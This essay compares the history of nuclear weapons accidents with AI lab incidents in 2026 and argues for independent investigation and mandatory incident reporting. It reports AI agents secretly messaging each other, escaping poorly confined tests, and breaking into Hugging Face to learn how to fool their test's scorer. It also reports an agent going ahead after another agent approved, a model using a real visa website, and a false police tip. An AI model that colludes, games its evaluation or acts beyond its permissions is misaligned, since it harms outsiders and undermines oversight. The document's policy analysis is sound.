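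Sandia's safer weapon design took about twenty years to reach half the stockpile, partly because officials were overconfident. Weaver quotes military statements from the 1960s that an accidental nuclear explosion was "essentially impossible" and that the chances were "so remote that they can be ruled out completely".

The accident record could not justify that confidence. By the 3/n rule, 32 accidents without a detonation show with 95% confidence only that the chance of one per accident is below about

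3/32 ≈ 9%,

whereas the Walske criteria allow one in a million. Even if all 1,250 weapons in Schlosser's records count as separate tests, the bound is only about 1 in 400. Some of the early bombs also had no nuclear core inside, so they provide no evidence about later designs.

Former officials disagree about the larger danger of an unintended nuclear war. In a chapter of *Nuclear Scholars Initiative* (Ahn, Davydov et al., 2015), Elise Rowan quotes a former air force chief of staff who put the chance of a missile launch without the president's authority "as close to zero as anything I can imagine". She contrasts him with former defense secretaries Robert McNamara and William Perry, who both thought luck had helped the world avoid nuclear war.

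### Normal accidents and reliable organisations

Charles Perrow, a sociologist who had studied the Three Mile Island accident, argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. Their parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators can't easily see. They are also tightly coupled, meaning that one failure leads quickly to the next and leaves little time to step in. Extra safety devices may make matters worse, because they add more parts that can interact. Perrow accepted that such accidents might be rare, but he thought people should abandon a technology if even a rare accident would be intolerable. He put nuclear weapons and nuclear power in that category.

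In the 1980s a group at Berkeley that included Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts studied organisations that did dangerous work with surprisingly few accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres. The group, who became known as high-reliability researchers, found that leaders put safety first, staff trained constantly and checked each other's work, and people close to a danger could act without waiting for orders. On an aircraft carrier, even a junior sailor can stop a landing. In one well-known case, a sailor reported losing a tool on the flight deck, where it could have wrecked an engine. Officers sent airborne aircraft to land elsewhere while the crew searched for the tool, and the next day they held a ceremony to commend the sailor.

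The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories on the American nuclear command system in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). The system's record seemed to support the high-reliability researchers, because it was complex and dangerous but had never caused a catastrophe. If Perrow was right, however, the archives should contain many near misses, and Sagan found plenty. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Minnesota mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and raised the alarm. At a base in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned the alarm into the signal for war. Pilots were preparing to take off in fighters armed with nuclear weapons when an officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

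Sagan also showed how a safety measure could create a new danger. The bomber that crashed near Thule had been monitoring an early-warning radar there so that commanders would not mistake a broken radio link for a Soviet attack. If one of its bombs had detonated near the base, commanders would have lost contact with both the radar and the bomber at the same time and received signs of a nuclear explosion, as they would in a real attack.

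Sagan found that the command system learned poorly from such events, partly because officers had reasons to hide mistakes or blame junior staff. Even learning from one failure may not prevent the next. In November 1979 a training tape made it look as if the Soviet Union had launched a massive attack, and seven months later a faulty computer chip produced another false warning. Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory was the better guide to nuclear weapons safety.

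La Porte replied in *A Strawman Speaks Up* (1994) that his group had never claimed that good organisation could prevent accidents for ever. They had described how a few unusual organisations achieved their safety records, and he thought the two approaches were complementary. The two camps can also interpret the same near miss differently. The bear incident suggests that a trivial event could set off a nuclear alarm, but one could reply that the officer on the runway was part of the system and did his job. We cannot learn from either interpretation how often an officer in his position would arrive too late.

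In 2009, Nancy Leveson, who developed the STPA method of hazard analysis, and three colleagues argued that both theories confuse reliability with safety. They also argued that the successful organisations were less tightly coupled than they seemed. For example, a pilot who cannot land on a carrier can usually circle or go to an airfield.

This last point is encouraging for AI labs. A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, and a bomber can't stop in mid-air, but a lab can pause a test at any time and lose only time and money. It can loosen the coupling in its work by testing fewer agents at once, separating their computers and pausing automatically when nobody answers an alert. It has less control over complexity, because nobody can predict everything thousands of interacting agents will do. Perrow's pessimism probably applies more to a model that has already copied itself to other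 people's computers, since the lab might no longer be able to pause it.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In May and June 2026 OpenAI was training several research models that it did not plan to release. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents that were supposed to work separately found ways to leave messages for each other and reach the internet. An internal team noticed some of this in late May, but the people who later dealt with the problem did not know about the messages or understand their importance. On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. Security staff opened an incident the next day, closed a known weakness and rebuilt the service. The rebuild happened to erase the agents' messages, and testing then resumed.

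By 8 July the agents were exchanging messages again. OpenAI was testing them on 898 hacking problems, 198 of which its models had never solved. Some of the unsolved problems may have been impossible. Agents stuck on them began to share their work, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They gained access to dozens of its servers and took a limited amount of private data.

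Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). One of OpenAI's monitoring tools raised an alert on 19 July, and on 20 July staff found evidence that OpenAI's agents were responsible. OpenAI learned of its role when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and found that Hugging Face had already revoked them (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

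OpenAI discovered that it was responsible nine days after the attack began and about eight weeks after the first sighting inside the company. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings. OpenAI admits that some of these warnings should have led to an earlier response.

On 26 August, OpenAI published a 37-page report, and METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page report. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents attacked mainly to learn how to fool the program that scored their test, rather than to steal the answers as press reports had suggested. They had found a way to produce the answers without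 solving the problems, but they expected the scoring program to reject answers obtained by cheating. According to OpenAI, its version of the program did not make that check, so the attack gained them nothing.

Some agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined in anyway, while others refused. During these tests, OpenAI was not running its software for monitoring models' written reasoning. The company estimates that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be optimistic if OpenAI has adjusted the software to recognise the behaviour it saw in July, as it did for part of its investigation.

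The outside investigation had tight limits. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI, which set the dates they could study and could remove any non-public information from their report. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report said so. The investigators had to rely on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long records. METR also worried that its report might discourage other labs from inviting investigators, but it stands by its findings.

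Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, lists questions that the investigators did not have permission to examine, including whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the agents had got into OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems, and whether OpenAI's investigation and planned repairs were adequate. Outsiders therefore know a good deal about what the agents did in one week of July, but have only OpenAI's own account of why it missed the warnings in May. Forlini notes that OpenAI also left out the exact instructions it gave the agents.

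### Other incidents and the case for ordinary bad security

Anthropic had similar problems. In July it disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, some of them dating back to April. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes two more cases, which Anthropic disclosed in October. In one, a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of an American visa form. When the copy would not load, the model found and used the real State Department website. Between May and August it submitted 20 incomplete applications, none of which the department processed. In the other, a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic did not notice until late September and told the police in early October. The police criticised the delay.

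According to Homeland Security News Wire, news emerged on 23 September that an OpenAI model had hacked into Medicare, the Australian government's healthcare portal. Random Lengths News refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped from tests and exploited weaknesses in other organisations' systems.

An essay in Breakthrough Journal, a magazine on technology and the environment, argues that people have read too much into these events. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI had unknowingly rewarded cheating during training. For the test, it gave the agents impossible problems and almost unlimited computing power, confined them poorly, and switched off the safeguards it uses in its products. The essay compares such tests to test flights, in which engineers push a new aircraft to extremes to learn how it fails. It finds no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in released models with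 reasonable safeguards.

OpenAI's results partly support the sceptics. When it repeated the hacking test with the instructions and surrounding software from its public chatbot, attempts to break into infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. But while poor security explains how the agents got out, it doesn't explain why hundreds of them then attacked another company. OpenAI and the essay explain the attack in much the same way, saying that training had rewarded cheating. Both the training and the security therefore need to be fixed, whether the problem is called misalignment or a badly designed test.

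The test-flight comparison also fails. Test pilots fly over deserts and oceans so that a crash won't hurt anyone on the ground, but the victims of these AI tests were outsiders who did not know a test was taking place. The causes were ordinary, but that is not very reassuring. Seat cushions caused the Thule crash, and a dropped socket destroyed the missile at Damascus. Perrow argues that ordinary failures can combine to produce an extraordinary accident.

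### Who must report, and who investigates

Neither the weapons programme nor the AI labs have a record that a regulator should copy as a whole.

| | US nuclear weapons | AI labs in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to report | Crews must report accidents to their commanders at once | State and EU laws cover some serious incidents; federal guidance is voluntary |
| Investigation | Usually the armed service involved, occasionally an outside panel | The lab, with outsiders if it invites them |
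| Time to disclosure | Often days for a crash, but decades for how dangerous it was | Days to months |
| Proof of correction | Laboratories test designs and check them every year, but old weapons stayed in service for decades | Mostly the lab's own statements |

The Hugging Face attack, one of the year's most important AI incidents, exposed gaps in existing AI laws. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* reports that California officials did not think the attack met the threshold for mandatory reporting. The state's law, SB 53, covers loss of control over a model only if this causes death or injury, and deception of a developer by its model only in certain circumstances. OpenAI did notify the European authorities, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation. GovAI wants reporting rules to cover near misses as well as accidents.

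Most reporting deadlines start when a company discovers an incident, so Anthropic could have met a 15-day deadline in the Philadelphia case even though it took about two months to notice the tip. A lab with weak monitoring would then have fewer incidents to report and look safer than a lab with good monitoring. A regulator should therefore require labs to publish how long each incident went unnoticed, and treat a long delay as a separate failure. The silo fire in Wyoming, which nobody noticed for five days, was a similar monitoring failure.

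METR has called for independent investigations into why AI agents misbehave. Investigators would determine which models and safeguards were involved, whether agents deceived people, whether particular training runs had encouraged the behaviour, and whether the planned fixes would address the cause (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*). A full investigation could take weeks or months, so METR suggests a narrower one first to establish the basic facts.

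Civil aviation is a better model for investigating AI accidents than nuclear weapons. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates civil air accidents and is independent of the agency that regulates airlines. Manufacturers lend it experts but do not write its conclusions. It can't order repairs, but it publishes its recommendations and tracks whether anyone carries them out. An equivalent body for AI would have been free to ask why OpenAI missed the warnings in May. The NTSB's approach would need some changes, because AI investigators would handle model weights and working attack methods, and could not publish everything they found.

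Hoefer points out that a good incident report could help someone sue the company, because it explains what went wrong and when the engineers knew about it. The US Air Force deals with this problem by holding two investigations after a serious accident. In the safety investigation, the air force can promise witnesses that it will not use their statements to punish them. A separate board gathers evidence for the public and the courts without using those statements. AI regulators could adopt this division almost unchanged, as long as both investigations were independent of the lab.

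### Washington moves towards mandatory reporting

In October 2026 the Super Intelligence Force, President Trump's AI task force, told developers to disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm. It warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). No new law supported this demand. At its first formal meeting, the task force asked Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had led the negotiations with Anthropic, to design a reporting process.

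The next day, 16 October, three federal agencies published ten voluntary practices for labs that train or test AI agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* sets out their definitions. A "control incident" occurs when agents take significant actions that nobody told them to take and that break the operator's rules or security measures, even if no outsider is harmed. A near miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident. Under these practices, labs should keep records that nobody can secretly alter, find the underlying causes, and restart work only when their leaders are satisfied with the remaining risk.

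The definition of a control incident excludes actions that an "adversarial source" instructed an agent to take, such as a hacker who hides commands in a web page. In the Hugging Face case, one agent had doubts about running unauthorised code but went ahead after another agent posted its approval. A lab might argue that the exclusion covers such a case because the second agent instructed the first. The agencies could prevent this by stating that instructions from the lab's own agents don't qualify for the exclusion.

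On 17 October Jay Clayton, who leads the task force, cited the visa applications as an example of why it was considering mandatory reporting. He said an agent's independence does not excuse its maker. "If your product does that, you are responsible," he said of products that hack into websites, according to MeriTalk.

Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, an Egyptian article that relies on Bloomberg's reporting, says that White House task force officials asked agencies in November to limit legal liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months, so that AI companies would be more willing to report them. Geller, in *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks*, instead describes the relief as protection for companies whose defences AI attackers have overwhelmed. A victim of an unusually strong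 attack may deserve some leniency, but giving the same relief to a lab whose own agents carried out the attack would leave it with less reason to prevent the next one. Aviation law offers narrower protection, barring the use of the NTSB's conclusions as evidence in lawsuits for damages while keeping airlines liable for accidents.

By early December, mandatory federal reporting was still under consideration. Michael was working on the reporting process with the companies, and the task force had until February to make its recommendations. CNA's list of milestones from the White House's 3 December meeting with AI companies includes none on incident reports. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, sees some signs that mandatory reporting to Congress could win enough votes to override a veto. In California, the governor's November proposals would expand the state's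 reporting rules.

Who receives the reports may affect how honest they are. Under the current plan, Anthropic would report its mistakes through a process designed by an official who had negotiated against it in a bitter dispute. American aviation had a similar problem in the 1970s, when pilots did not trust the regulator with reports of their errors. Since 1976, pilots have sent these reports to NASA, which removes the names before sharing the lessons. Pilots who report an accidental violation within ten days normally avoid a penalty, but this protection does not cover crimes or accidents. AI engineers could report near misses in the same way, but the agency that receives the reports needs enough experts to study them.

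The obvious candidate to receive accident reports is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, the small Commerce Department centre that tests AI models. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) describes a centre that has $10 million a year, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Its British counterpart has about eight times as much money. According to two former officials, the White House recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Until the centre has more staff and independence, a reporting law might produce many reports that few people have time to read.

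### Signs of a working safety culture

An advisory group to the IAEA introduced the term "safety culture" after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster. It refers to the shared habits that determine whether an organisation's staff report, heed and correct dangers. Any company can say that safety is its first priority, so an inspector needs evidence that is harder to fake.

Near-miss counts are useful evidence, but people often misread them. Suppose two labs run the same number of agents, and one records 200 near misses in a year while the other records three. The first lab may be more dangerous, or staff at the second may not be looking or may be afraid to report. An inspector can tell the difference by planting harmless breaches and counting how many each lab reports. If a lab's bonuses depend on having few incidents, its managers have a reason to hide them.

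Inspectors should also look at what has happened to people who stopped work or raised an objection, especially those who turned out to be wrong. The sailor who lost his tool caused his ship a lot of trouble, but his officers thanked him. If a lab praises engineers only when their alarms turn out to be real, everyone else learns to wait until they are certain. OpenAI denies that it dismissed three researchers for raising safety concerns, but any colleagues who believe it did may still keep quiet.

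Safety decisions that cost money are better evidence of a lab's commitment to safety than its policies are. The summer's pauses in training count in the labs' favour, but stopping work because of a near miss would be stronger evidence. So would a list of known flaws, with a deadline for each repair and the name of someone outside the team who has tested the repair. Repairs that repeatedly miss their deadlines deserve particular attention.

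An inspector could check several of these habits at once by tracing what happened to an old warning in a lab's files. At OpenAI, the report of messages between agents in late May 2026 would be a good choice. The inspector would ask who received it, how long they took to read it, whether any of them could have stopped the training run, and what would happen if someone filed the same report today.
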